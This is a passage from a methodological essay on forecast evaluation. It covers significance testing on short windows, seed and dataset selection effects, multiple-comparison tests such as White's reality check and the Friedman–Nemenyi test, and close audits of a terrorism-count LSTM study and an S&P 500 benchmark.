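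The remedies for short windows, the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction and the wave-based fixed-smoothing test, changed these error rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. Both address the variance estimate, but the problem here is skewness. Most weeks slightly favour the narrower interval, and a few heavily favour the wider one. A bootstrap version that takes its thresholds from resampled data captures this asymmetry, and its error rate stayed at or below 3.6% in all cases but one.

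Coelho also examined the problem on real data, using six risk models for seven stock indices. The models forecast the loss that should be exceeded on only 2.5% of days and the average loss on those days. Coelho applied the test to separate windows of 250 days and checked each significant result against the ranking on all the other days. Results that favoured the less cautious model contradicted that ranking in 18.4% of cases, compared with 6.9% for results that favoured the more cautious one. The 95% interval for this gap is wide, from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points, because the windows share the same crises.

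For forecasts of the average loss on the worst days, Coelho proves that an analyst can show the less cautious forecaster was worse on the days when it was less cautious, without assuming anything about how large losses can get. Showing that it was better requires such an assumption, because one large enough loss could always reverse the result.

Concentrating the test on the tail often makes poor use of a short window. Lerch and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two distributions, to argue for basing such tests on the ordinary log score, even when extreme events are the main interest. The log score also uses the ordinary weeks, in which a model's wrong spread can usually be detected sooner.

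### When the result is not significant

In the department's example, the statistic of 1.42 means that the data are compatible with no difference between smoothing and the network, but also with a large one. The 95% interval for the mean loss difference, using the normal approximation, runs from −0.46 to 2.86, so the network's true advantage could be more than twice the observed 1.2.

If the true advantage is 1.2, the test also has only about a 29% chance of giving a significant result on a 52-week window. Raising that to 80% would take about 204 weeks. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a short window is therefore weak evidence that the two forecasters are equally accurate. The same caution applies to the PM10 study, where the differences were not significant at most of the European stations.

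To claim that two forecasters are practically equivalent, the analyst has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. Suppose the department would ignore differences in mean squared error below 0.5. Even if the observed difference had been zero, the interval would have run from −1.66 to 1.66, so 52 weeks of data would have been too few to establish equivalence.

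The department still has to choose a model. If the two cost the same to run, the network is the better guess, because it is estimated to be more accurate and waiting for significance would only delay the decision. If the network needs a specialist to maintain it, the department can reasonably keep exponential smoothing until stronger evidence justifies the extra cost.

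## Many models, many series and repeated training runs

The Diebold–Mariano test suits an analyst who chose both forecasters before seeing any results. Many studies instead test a long list of models and then pick the one with the lowest error. Each training run of a neural network adds another model to that list, because it produces a different forecaster. The model with the lowest test error has usually also been lucky in that window, so its error there tends to be lower than its error later.

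### The lowest of thirty runs

Suppose the IT department trains one network with 30 different seeds and tests every run on the same 52 weeks. The runs' mean squared errors average 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Exponential smoothing has an error of 4.8, so a typical run loses to it. But if the runs' errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of the 30 will be about two standard deviations below the mean, or about 4.6. Each run has only a 16% chance of beating smoothing, but the chance that at least one does is over 99%. An analyst who reports only the best run, as some papers on stock forecasting do, will almost certainly conclude that the network is more accurate.

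| Equally good candidates | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lowest error, in standard deviations below the mean | 0 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 |

The same arithmetic applies to 30 architectures or 30 network sizes if the analyst chooses between them on the test weeks.

How the chosen run will do next year depends on why it scored well. If the runs differed only in how well they happened to match these 52 weeks, its expected error in a similar year is 5.0, the same as any other run's. If half of the variance between the runs' errors reflects lasting differences between the trained networks, its expected error is about 4.8, no better than smoothing's.

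Exponential smoothing has no random step, so one number describes its result on this window. The network's error varies between training runs, and the right way to summarize it depends on what the department will use. If the department will train once and keep the result, the right summary is the mean and spread of the 30 errors. If it will use the validation weeks to pick a seed, the analyst should do the same and test only that run. The department could also average the forecasts of all 30 networks. The squared error of that average can't exceed the mean squared error of the individual runs, and it is often clearly lower.

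### Thirty seeds on one window

All 30 runs are tested on the same outages and quiet spells. In the earlier 52-week comparison of smoothing with a network, variation between weeks alone gave the mean loss difference a standard error of 0.85. If that also holds here, a single run has a total standard error of √(0.85² + 0.2²) = 0.87, and averaging 30 runs only reduces it to 0.85. A t-test that treats the 30 errors as independent evidence would use a standard error of 0.2/√30 = 0.037, which is about 23 times too small for a claim about other periods.

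Bouthillier and colleagues give a general formula for the variance of an average over k runs:

variance of the average = v/k + ρv(k − 1)/k

Here v is the variance of one run, and ρ is the average correlation between runs that share something, such as their data or tuned settings. More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches ρv. In their experiments, repeating the training with only the initial weights changed was worth at most about two fully independent runs, however many times they repeated it.

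*SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the activity of groups of brain cells, gives an extreme example. On one accuracy score, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.0003, while the standard error across 39 recording sessions was about 0.015. Two of the better architectures differed by 0.020, which is more than 60 times the seed deviation but only about 1.3 standard errors across sessions. Someone who checked only the variation across seeds would therefore have thought a doubtful ranking was certain.

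### Seed variation against published gains

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues studied variance in results on five tasks, including image classification and text analysis but no forecasting. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much, and repeating the search for good settings caused about as much as changing the weights. Together, these effects were about as large as the typical published improvement.

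Recent forecasting papers give a more mixed picture. Many use the ETT datasets, which contain measurements from two electrical transformers, taken hourly in ETTh1 and ETTh2 and every 15 minutes in ETTm1 and ETTm2. *OrangeTree* (2026) presents a forecaster built from linear models and trees. It uses one fixed seed for its main results and checks three datasets with five seeds. *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) compares four neural forecasters over several seeds. The table shows mean squared errors on rescaled data.

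| Source | Dataset | Lead of the best model over the second | Spread over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OrangeTree* | ETTh1 | 0.006 | 0.008 (best model only) |
| *OrangeTree* | ETTm1 | 0.011 | 0.001 (best model only) |
| *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization* | ETTm1 | 0.012 | 0.005 and 0.004 |
| *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization* | ETTm2 | 0.001 | 0.003 and 0.003 |
| *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization* | ETTh1 | 0.005 | 0.005 and 0.006 |

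If the spreads in the second paper are standard deviations, the model with the worse average would come first in a comparison of one run per model about 40% of the time on ETTm2, but only about 3% of the time on ETTm1.

Results can vary more between training runs at long horizons. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) tested one network with five seeds. The standard deviation of the error across seeds reached 0.013 on ETTh1 for forecasts of 720 steps, nearly 3% of the error, but never exceeded 0.001 on a weather dataset. On ETTm1 at 96 steps it was 0.006. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) illustrates the field's usual style of reporting with a table in which three methods score 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on that same task. Those differences are smaller than the 0.006 standard deviation, so they cannot rank the methods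 without repeated runs.

In other studies the seeds hardly matter. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports standard deviations over ten seeds that are small compared with its average gains. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) repeated both tuning and training with three seeds and ranked seven forecasters on three measures for each of four datasets. The same forecaster came first in each of the 12 rankings whichever seed was used, though the exact order of the others varied.

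Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, compared nine networks on 12 financial assets and attributed at most 0.04% of the variance in errors to the random seed. A few very poor models can inflate the total variance, making the seed's share tiny even if its effect exceeds the gap between the two best models. The seed is still unlikely to explain the winner here, because ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had the lowest error in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon.

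### Tuning and "implementation details"

An analyst's choices can change a model's error much more than the random seed does. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) tuned DLinear, a simple linear model, on the weather dataset, and its error at 96 steps fell 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168.

Input length probably accounts for part of this gain. According to *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025), most comparisons use the last 96 values as input. DLinear's developers had already warned that it underfits with fewer than 336 input values. Models can have equal access to the past without using the same input length, and requiring the same length for every model can handicap one of them.

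Even when models get the same number of tuning trials, some may complete far fewer. *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave six networks 20 trials each per dataset. On electricity data, 85% of TimeMixer's trials ran out of memory, against 10% of Autoformer's, so TimeMixer's result rests on about three completed trials and Autoformer's on about 18. TimeMixer had the lowest error on ETTh1, where few of its trials crashed, but only the fifth lowest on electricity, where more memory might have changed its rank.

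Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, examined a choice that papers often leave to the code, namely whether a global model also has some parameters of its own for each series. They added or removed these parameters and trained each version with three seeds. On electricity data the errors were:

| Model | All parameters shared | Some parameters for each series |
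|---|---|---|
| Crossformer | 0.146 | 0.141 |
| Plain transformer | 0.151 | 0.136 |
| iTransformer | 0.154 | 0.139 |
| TimeMixer | 0.180 | 0.151 |

The standard deviation over seeds was at most 0.003. iTransformer beats TimeMixer when both have the extra parameters or neither does. But TimeMixer with them beats iTransformer without them, and a reader would probably credit TimeMixer's architecture for the win. On road traffic data, the extra parameters made all four models worse, though TimeMixer only barely.

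### Three winners from one set of results

Each of the five models Brigato and colleagues compared came from a paper that reported strong results on the usual benchmarks. TimeMixer's developers, for example, reported that their model had the lowest squared error in 94% of cases in one of their two setups. To check such results, Brigato and colleagues trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets, with up to 40 tuning trials per search and three seeds for the final models. They then left out parts of their results and recalculated the average errors.

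| Results included | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 | **0.57** |
| Without the MotorImagery dataset | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | **0.48** |
| Six datasets, without 96-step forecasts | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
| Six datasets, without 192-step forecasts | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
| Six datasets, without 336-step forecasts | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
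| Six datasets, without 720-step forecasts | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

Three different models can rank first, depending on which of the four horizons is left out. DLinear wins without the 336-step forecasts, largely because leaving them out removes its worst result on a single dataset of exchange rates and keeps its best. Its error on that dataset was 2.21 at 336 steps, about twice that of the other models, but 0.57 at 720 steps, where theirs were around 1.5. Some of the other gaps are only one or two thousandths, and a new set of seeds might well reverse them.

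The ranking also depends on whether each model is scored by its mean or its best run over three seeds. By average rank on absolute error, iTransformer leads on the mean and TimeMixer leads on the best run. Reporting only the best run also hides failures. PatchTST's error on 96-step forecasts of Beijing air quality averaged 1.67, but was 0.52 in its best run. TimeMixer is missing from the table because its error on 336-step exchange-rate forecasts averaged 134,815, against 1.58 in its best run. Such failures matter to a department that trains a network only once.

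The models can still differ substantially on a particular dataset. iTransformer's error on MotorImagery was 1.69, less than half that of any competitor, and someone with similar data has good reason to prefer it. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, extended the comparison to eight models and about 5,000 networks and again found that slight changes in the setup changed the conclusions.

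### Choosing four datasets

Few papers test on as many as 14 datasets, and the choice of datasets can determine the result. Meyer and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Roque and colleagues searched a large set of benchmark results for favourable subsets. By picking four datasets, they could present 46% of the models as the best. The choice of datasets affected the rankings of deep learning models more than those of classical models.

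*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes the same point about classifying time series, using an indefensible method. The method deletes the first quarter of every series and then applies a standard distance measure. It beat the standard measure on all 20 hand-picked datasets, but results on the full archive confirmed that it is worthless. A reader who sees only the 20 results can't tell whether the researchers chose those datasets before or after running the experiments.

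One objection is that few researchers choose datasets to make their model look good. Most use the datasets from earlier papers, or as many as they have time for. The 46% is also a worst case, because it is the share of models for which some favourable set of four datasets exists. It doesn't mean that datasets chosen without that aim would put the wrong model first 46% of the time.

Selection can also happen without intent. Suppose 200 teams each develop a new model and compare it honestly with nine rivals, and all the models are equally good. About 20 teams will find their own model in first place by luck. If only those 20 publish, the literature will contain 20 new "best" models that are no better than their rivals. The same thing can happen when one team keeps adjusting its model until it wins on the datasets it happens to have. Standard datasets prevent teams from choosing their own test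 data, but hundreds of models then compete on the same data, so the leader is still selected as the best of many.

Testing on more datasets helps, as does naming them before the first experiment. There are 1,001 ways to choose four datasets from a collection of 14, and testing on all 14 removes that choice.

### Tests for several candidates

Suppose 30 candidates are exactly as accurate as smoothing, and the analyst tests each one against it at the 5% level, looking only for improvements. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 79%. Four methods deal with this problem.

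| Method | Question | Error it limits | Evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's reality check | Does any candidate beat the benchmark? | Finding a winner when there is none | Many periods |
| Hansen's test of superior predictive ability | Same | Same | Many periods |
| Model confidence set | Which candidates could be the best? | Leaving out the best one | Many periods |
| Friedman test with Nemenyi comparisons | Do average ranks differ, and for which pairs? | Finding a difference when all are equal | Many series |

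White published the reality check in 2000. Its statistic is the largest average advantage over the benchmark among all the candidates, multiplied by √n for n weeks. To find out how large the statistic would be by luck, the analyst resamples blocks of neighbouring weeks, using the same weeks for every candidate. In each resample, the analyst subtracts each candidate's original average advantage from its new one, which makes all the candidates equal to the benchmark, and recomputes the statistic from these differences. The p-value is the share of resamples whose statistic is at least as large as the original.

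With 30 independent candidates, the best one must be about 2.93 standard errors ahead, compared with 1.64 for a single candidate. The threshold is lower for one network trained with 30 different seeds, because the runs make similar errors in the same weeks. The resampling accounts for this automatically.

The reality check treats every candidate as equal to the benchmark, even those that are much worse, so adding bad models can raise the threshold for good ones. Hansen's 2005 test first divides each candidate's average advantage by its standard error. It then stops treating candidates as equal to the benchmark if they trail it by more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, which is 1.66 for 52 weeks. If 20 of the 30 candidates are that poor, the threshold drops from 2.93 to about 2.57 standard errors.

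Hansen, Lunde and Nason's model confidence set needs no benchmark. The analyst tests whether all the models are equally accurate, removes the worst one if the test rejects this, and repeats until it no longer does. In long windows, a 90% set contains the best model at least 90% of the time. In short windows, almost every model may remain in the set, so being in it is weak evidence of quality.

Like the Diebold–Mariano test, these three methods assume that the loss differences are stable and that their autocorrelation dies out. The analyst also has to include every candidate tried. For example, a reality check on only the 30 best of 300 networks uses a threshold that is far too low.

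The Friedman test looks across series instead. The analyst ranks k models on each of N series and computes each model's average rank R. The statistic is

12N/(k(k + 1)) × [sum of R² − k(k + 1)²/4]

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom if the models are equally good. Under Nemenyi's method, two models then differ significantly if their average ranks are at least q√(k(k + 1)/(6N)) apart, where q depends on the number of models. Forecasters also call this combination "multiple comparison with the best", as Corani and colleagues note, and their warning about ranks from short test sets applies to it.

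Brigato and colleagues applied the Friedman test to six models, their original five and iPatch, a hybrid they built for the purpose. The average ranks over 14 datasets ran from 3.07 to 3.71, and the p-value was 0.95. With the critical value for six models (q = 2.85), Nemenyi's method requires a gap of 2.02 between two average ranks for significance. The largest gap was 0.64, which would be significant only with about 140 datasets, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

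They did report one significant difference, with iPatch beating iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets. The exact two-sided p-value for that result is 0.057, and the pair was one of 15 compared. If all six models were equally good, chance alone would produce nearly one such result on average. The finding is more credible if they planned this comparison in advance, which they may have done, since they designed iPatch as an upgrade of iTransformer.

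The rank tests depend above all on the series being independent. If an analyst entered each of the 14 datasets ten times, the required gap would drop from 2.02 to 0.64, although the copies add no information. Real collections have milder versions of this problem, such as ETTh1 and ETTm1, which describe the same electrical transformer at two sampling frequencies. Meyer and colleagues point out that most evaluations of pretrained forecasters use many series but only one time split for each, so a shock that affects many of the series can look like many separate results.

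Saidd's rank test treats 24 results as independent, but they come from 12 assets at two horizons each, and the four cryptocurrencies among them tend to rise and fall together. A cautious analyst could average the ranks within cryptocurrencies, currencies and share indices and count only three results. With nine models, Nemenyi's method would then require a gap of almost seven places between two models' average ranks for the difference to be significant. That is probably too strict, since assets of the same class don't move in perfect step. But even with 24 independent results, the method would require a gap of 2.45, and the gap between ModernTCN (average rank 1.33) and the runner-up, PatchTST (2.00), was only 0.67.

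## Two small studies examined

Readers of a single paper can't see the runs its authors left out, but they can often check more from the printed numbers than the authors intended. Of the two studies below, one reports that a neural network cut the error by a third, and the other reports that no network beat the naive forecast.

### Reproducing, replicating and testing robustness

Reproducing a study means running the same code on the same data and getting the same numbers. Replicating it means asking the same question of new data, such as later years or another country. A result is robust if it holds under other reasonable choices on the original data, such as a different split date or metric. Some fields swap the first two terms. A study can be reproducible without being replicable or robust. If a rolling average includes the target week, for example, rerunning the code repeats the leak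 and gives the same result. The PM10 result from Elche was not robust, because it changed with the data filter.

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to reimplement 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. In forecasting, Boylan, Goodwin and colleagues (2015) describe in *Reproducibility in Forecasting Research* how two teams separately tried to reproduce a 2003 paper by Miller and Williams on seasonal forecasting. The teams' results roughly matched each other but not the original, even after Miller and Williams answered their questions, and they reached different conclusions about when the method helps. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. In their own case study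 on predicting civil wars, complex models no longer clearly beat logistic regression after the leaks were corrected. These studies don't give a failure rate for forecasting papers, because Raff covered machine learning in general, Boylan and colleagues examined one paper, and Kapoor and Narayanan counted known failures without a total number of papers to compare them with.

### Weekly terrorist attacks in twelve regions

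Adegoke (2025), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, forecast the weekly number of terrorist attacks in 12 world regions one week ahead, using the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2016. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads each window of past weeks both forwards and backwards, performed best. Reading backwards causes no leakage as long as the window ends before the target week. Adegoke reports training on data up to 2003, validating on 2003 to 2010 and testing on 2010 to 2016, about 360 weeks.

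| Model | RMSE | MAE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 6.38 | 3.94 | 0.54 |
| LSTM with attention | 9.19 | 5.77 | 0.05 |
| Linear regression | 9.89 | 5.61 | −0.10 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 9.96 | 5.62 | −0.12 |
| Moving average | 10.09 | 7.92 | −0.15 |
| SARIMA | 11.52 | 9.96 | −0.50 |

As described, the design avoids several mistakes that many small studies make. The split follows time order, the scaling uses only training data, and the validation weeks decide which version of each network to keep. The comparison includes a seasonal naive forecast. The table also shows that the attention network has a higher MAE than linear regression, which doesn't help the case for neural networks. Adegoke released the code and, according to the announcement of the paper, the processed data and trained weights.

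A lucky seed is unlikely to explain the network's lead. Every experiment used seed 42, but what should be the same network has RMSEs of 6.38, 6.19 and 6.14 in different tables because it was retrained each time. That spread of 0.24 is small compared with the gap of 3.5 to linear regression. With only one seed tested, a much larger seed effect remains possible, but it would have to be extreme to explain the lead.

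### Checks on the printed numbers

Rearranging the formula for R² gives the variance of the test outcomes:

variance of test outcomes = RMSE² / (1 − R²)

For all four baselines, the unrounded figures give 88.48, which suggests that the baselines were scored on the same targets. The match also shows that the figures come from pooling all the rows. The paper describes them as averages of 12 regional values, but such averages would not satisfy the formula so exactly for every model.

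The same calculation undermines one of the paper's main findings, that the network needs a long history. Adegoke trained it on four lengths of history and reported that the error more than tripled with only five years of data.

| History | RMSE | R² | Implied variance of test outcomes | RMSE divided by their standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, from 1970 | 6.38 | 0.547 | 90 | 0.67 |
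| 20 years | 7.12 | 0.638 | 140 | 0.60 |
| 10 years | 12.22 | 0.330 | 223 | 0.82 |
| 5 years | 20.34 | −0.295 | 319 | 1.14 |

The target variance differs between rows, so the four versions were not tested on the same weeks. The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the testing. In one, each version has its own 70/15/15 split, so the five-year version is tested only on the last part of its five years. In the other, all four are tested on 2010 to 2016, so the five-year version would have trained on part of its test period. The variances fit the first account. In that case, the five-year version did not train on its test data, but the rising RMSE partly reflects more variable targets. The 20-year version had the lowest error relative to the spread of its targets. The five-year version had a larger error than a constant forecast, but with so few test weeks it isn't clear whether the short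 history or the test period was the cause.

Input windows of 20, 30 and 40 weeks had test RMSEs of 6.28, 6.19 and 6.45. The paper calls 30 weeks optimal, though elsewhere it calls 20 weeks optimal. Choosing 30 weeks from these errors uses the test data, which the stated protocol rules out. The range of 0.26 is also about as large as the 0.24 difference between retrained copies of the same network. The announcement gives 6.19 as the headline result, while the abstract gives 6.38. Using the lower figure raises the improvement over linear regression only slightly, from 35% to 37%.

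A more serious problem is that a variance of 88 looks impossible for the stated test set. Miller (2017) reports in *Overview* that 87% of the attacks in 2016 were in three regions: the Middle East and North Africa, South Asia, and Sub-Saharan Africa. The database has more than 13,400 attacks for that year, so these three regions averaged about 74 a week each, and the other nine averaged fewer than 4 each. That difference alone gives the 2016 counts a variance of at least 930. Since 2016 is a seventh of the test period, the variance for the whole period would be above 130 even if the counts never varied in any other year.

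The paper lists 29,406 samples for the full history and 12,498, 6,234 and 3,114 for the shorter ones. Each count equals the number of weeks times the 12 regions, minus 30. If the code had built 30-week windows separately for each region, it would have lost 30 samples per region, or 360 in all. The loss of only 30 suggests that it moved a single window down one long table containing all the regions.

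The effect of that would depend on how the table is sorted. If it is sorted by week, a window of 30 rows covers two and a half weeks of all 12 regions instead of 30 weeks of one. If it is sorted by region, some windows join the end of one region's history to the start of another's. The last 15% of rows would then contain nearly two regions' entire histories instead of the final years of all 12, so the split would not be chronological. Sorting by region could also explain the low variance, but an unreported transformation of the counts could too. This remains a conjecture until someone checks the code.

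The row count also conflicts with the paper's statement that it left out 1993, a year missing from the database. The 47 calendar years from 1970 to 2016, including 1993, contain about 2,452 weeks, and the table has 2,453 rows per region.

The network's reported parameter count also doesn't match its description. With 16 inputs per week and a final hidden layer of 32 units, the network would have 39,489 parameters under the usual way of counting. The paper gives 36,673, the exact count for 13 inputs and no 32-unit layer. This mismatch needn't affect accuracy, but a team that rebuilt the network from the text would be testing a different one.

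### What the baselines leave open

The network's advantage depends on recent averages. When Adegoke removed the means and standard deviations of the last 4, 12 and 52 weeks from its inputs, its RMSE rose from 6.14 to 10.20, slightly worse than the seasonal naive forecast. The natural baselines are therefore last week's count and the mean of the last four weeks. Adegoke tested a moving average but not last week's count, and didn't report the average's length or whether it was updated during the test period. The study also has no count regression, although most regions have few attacks in a typical week.

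Linear regression supposedly had the same inputs as the network, including the recent averages. Yet its RMSE (9.89) and MAE (5.61) are almost the same as those of the seasonal naive forecast (9.96 and 5.62). That would be expected if its main input was the count from a year earlier, the only lagged count in the paper's list of features. The abstract calls the regression a "linear lag-regression baseline". If it had only that lag, the comparison behind the 35% improvement was between different inputs as much as different models.

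SARIMA's result is just as hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report whether the model received each new count. Without updates, a model fitted on data up to 2003 would be forecasting seven to fourteen years ahead. The typical SARIMA model here used no differencing, so its distant forecasts would settle near the average of the training years. A constant forecast that was 6.6 attacks a week too high or too low would also get an R² of −0.50. The score is consistent with a model that was never updated, but a badly fitted model with updates could score the same.

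All four baselines have a negative R², which the paper cites as a reason to try more expressive models. The network's R² of 0.54 shows that the counts are fairly predictable from recent averages, so the baselines could equally have failed because none of them had access to the recent level of the series.

Changes in how the database was compiled would make that access especially valuable. START, the University of Maryland research consortium that maintains the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), warns in *Using GTD* that differences in attack levels before and after 1 January 1998, 1 April 2008 and 1 January 2012 partly reflect changes in data collection, and advises researchers to adjust for them. The last date falls inside the stated test period. START's *History of the GTD* adds that comparing 2011 directly with 2012 probably overstates the increase in attacks. A network that sees a four-week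 average can adapt to such a jump within a month, while a forecast fixed years earlier can't. Part of the network's measured advantage may therefore come from adapting to changes in data collection.

Adegoke's paired t-tests on 12 regional errors can't support a claim about future years, because all the errors come from the same period. The t-statistic reported for the network against linear regression, 6.84, is also surprisingly high for data like these. If the network had improved the three busiest regions by the same amount and left the other nine unchanged, the statistic would be 1.9, however large the improvement. A value of 6.84 requires similar absolute gains almost everywhere, including in regions with only a few attacks a week.

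The results also don't show why the bidirectional network won. The paper attributes the win to reading the input in both directions, but the losing attention network also had different layer sizes and a different number of inputs. Comparing the bidirectional network with a one-directional LSTM of the same size would isolate the effect of direction. The paper mentions plans for this comparison but reports no result.

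The released files should answer some of these questions directly, while others need new runs.

| Open question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the test rows cover 2010–2016 in every region? | How the code sorts and cuts the table |
| Do the recent averages stop before the target week? | Whether the code shifts them by one week |
| Did linear regression receive those averages? | Its list of inputs |
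| Did SARIMA receive new counts during the test? | Its forecasting loop |
| Would last week's count, a four-week mean or a count regression do as well? | New forecasts on the released data |
| How much does the seed matter? | Retraining with, say, 30 seeds |

The issue in the second row could change the headline result most. In the paper's forecast equation, the inputs and the target both end at week t, although the text describes a forecast one week ahead. This may be careless notation, but if the recent averages include the target week, the network's inputs were partly computed from the value it was supposed to forecast.

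The paper's own figures therefore support neither its finding about long histories nor its choice of a 30-week window. The test set can't match the paper's description unless the counts were transformed. It remains unknown whether a bidirectional LSTM beats good simple forecasts of weekly attacks.

### An audit on the S&P 500

Sitaula and Opitz (2026) also criticize the use of favorable test sets and too few baselines in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*. They forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500 from nine inputs, including the last close, interest rates, unemployment and measures of volatility. The training data run from January 2006 to about September 2021, and the test data cover the next 966 trading days, up to July 2025. They tuned 24 network designs on validation data and trained each one 30 times, for a total of 720 runs.

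| Forecaster | Mean RMSE, index points | Standard deviation over 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 53.16 | none |
| Recurrent network, three layers | 53.97 | 0.31 |
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | 0.56 |
| LSTM, two layers | 54.41 | 0.50 |
| Best linear model (lasso) | 54.63 | none |
| Recurrent network, one layer | 56.27 | 0.83 |

No design beat the naive forecast on average. The table shows one design of each type, chosen mostly for its low error on the test days. Choosing designs this way normally makes the networks look more accurate than they are, so their failure to beat the naive forecast is more convincing.

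Sitaula and Opitz blame three practices for the much better results in other papers: smoothing the test targets, leaving out the naive forecast, and reporting only the best of several runs. They estimate that smoothing lowers the reported RMSE by 10 to 20 points and picking the best run lowers it by 1 to 3. Together, they write, these practices can turn an RMSE of about 55 into a reported 34. They present this as a quantitative account, but they show no run with smoothed targets, so the 10 to 20 points are an assertion. In the introduction they also claim that each practice can change RMSE by an order of magnitude, which their own figures contradict. Leaving out the naive forecast only hides that a model's RMSE is poor, without changing it.

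Their tables do support the figure for how much picking the best run lowers the error. With 30 runs, the lowest error is typically about two standard deviations below the mean, which is 1.1 points for the one-layer LSTM and 2.9 for the least stable LSTM design. The one-layer recurrent networks were the worst family on average, but the best of their 180 runs scored 52.99, just below the naive forecast, so someone who reported only that run could have claimed that these networks beat the naive forecast.

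A simple calculation makes the claim about smoothing plausible too. Suppose the index is a random walk on which the naive forecast has an RMSE of 53.16, and the analyst replaces each closing level with the average of the closing levels on that day, the day before and the day after. This smoothing is cruder than the wavelet methods such papers use but has a similar effect.

| What the naive forecast repeats | Target | RMSE |
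|---|---|---|
| Today's close | Tomorrow's close | 53.2 |
| Today's close | Tomorrow's smoothed value | 39.6 |
| Today's smoothed value | Tomorrow's smoothed value | 30.7 |

In the second row, the error falls by 13.5 points with no change to the forecast. In the third row, the smoothing puts tomorrow's close into the forecast, so nobody could make it in practice. A network with an RMSE of 34 on such a series would look 36% better than the naive forecast on unsmoothed data, yet it would have a larger error than the naive forecast on the smoothed data. The missing baseline matters because scoring the naive forecast on the same targets would expose the smoothing.

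### A null result with some force

To test whether the networks differ in accuracy from the naive forecast, Sitaula and Opitz averaged the forecasts of ten training runs for each of two designs and applied the Diebold–Mariano test. The averaged forecasts had an RMSE of 53.90 for the LSTM (p = 0.18) and 53.71 for the three-layer recurrent network (p = 0.25). The naive forecast was slightly more accurate than both, but neither difference was statistically significant.

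The paper's conclusion that the test set lacks the power to demonstrate any meaningful difference is too modest. The LSTM average's mean squared error was 79.5 higher than the naive forecast's, and the test statistic of 1.35 implies a standard error of about 59. The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from roughly −36 to 195. Since the naive forecast's mean squared error is 2,826, the LSTM average's could plausibly be anything from 1.3% lower to 6.9% higher. For the recurrent network, the range is 1.5% lower to 5.6% higher. A 30% reduction in RMSE would mean a 51% reduction in mean squared error, so for these models and dates the data clearly rule out the kind of improvement that other papers report, but not an improvement of 1%, which a trader might care about.

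The intervals may be too narrow, both because they don't account for autocorrelation in the loss differences and because squared error gives enormous weight to a few days. On 9 April 2025, the index rose by about 474 points after a pause in US tariffs, and that day alone accounts for about 8% of the naive forecast's total squared error over the 966 days. If the LSTM average had forecast 20 points below the previous close for that day, the resulting extra error would make up a quarter of its total disadvantage. Which forecaster comes out ahead could therefore depend on a handful of such days.

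The audit also relies on one held-out window. The 2008 financial crisis and the crash of 2020 both fall in the training data, so the test doesn't show how the networks would have done in either. Sitaula and Opitz acknowledge this and suggest evaluating over several rolling windows in future work. Their result still deserves more trust than a surprising win on a window of the same length would, because it fits decades of research on efficient markets. It applies only to daily closing levels with these inputs. Sitaula and Opitz suggest that volatility, returns or intraday prices may be easier to forecast.

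The index was at about 4,500 when the test began and later passed 6,000, well above anything in the training data. Hewamalage and colleagues show that machine-learning models trained on the levels of a rising series, without differencing, have very little capacity to forecast values above the training range. Sitaula and Opitz describe no differencing, so it is puzzling that all 24 designs come within six points of the naive forecast on average. The networks may have learned a nearly linear rule that extends beyond that range, or Sitaula and Opitz may have left out a step. If the networks did forecast levels directly, training them on daily changes would have been a fairer test, because a network could then match the naive forecast just by predicting zero.

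The paper doesn't link to its code, so readers can't settle this as they could with the terrorism study. They also can't explain why the best recurrent network's RMSE is 53.97 ± 0.31 in the table but 54.62 ± 0.64 in the text, or why RMSprop was selected to train several designs when the described search didn't include it. Neither discrepancy undermines the main conclusion, because both RMSEs are above 53.16. The linear models also received only the latest day's inputs while the networks received five days, so the ranking of networks against linear models is less secure than the ranking of both against the naive forecast.

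### What a small study should report

None of the following needs more than a few pages or a day of extra computing for a study of this size.

- **The claim.** State whether the result is about these test dates, this fitted model or the method in general, and which decisions came before anyone saw a test error.
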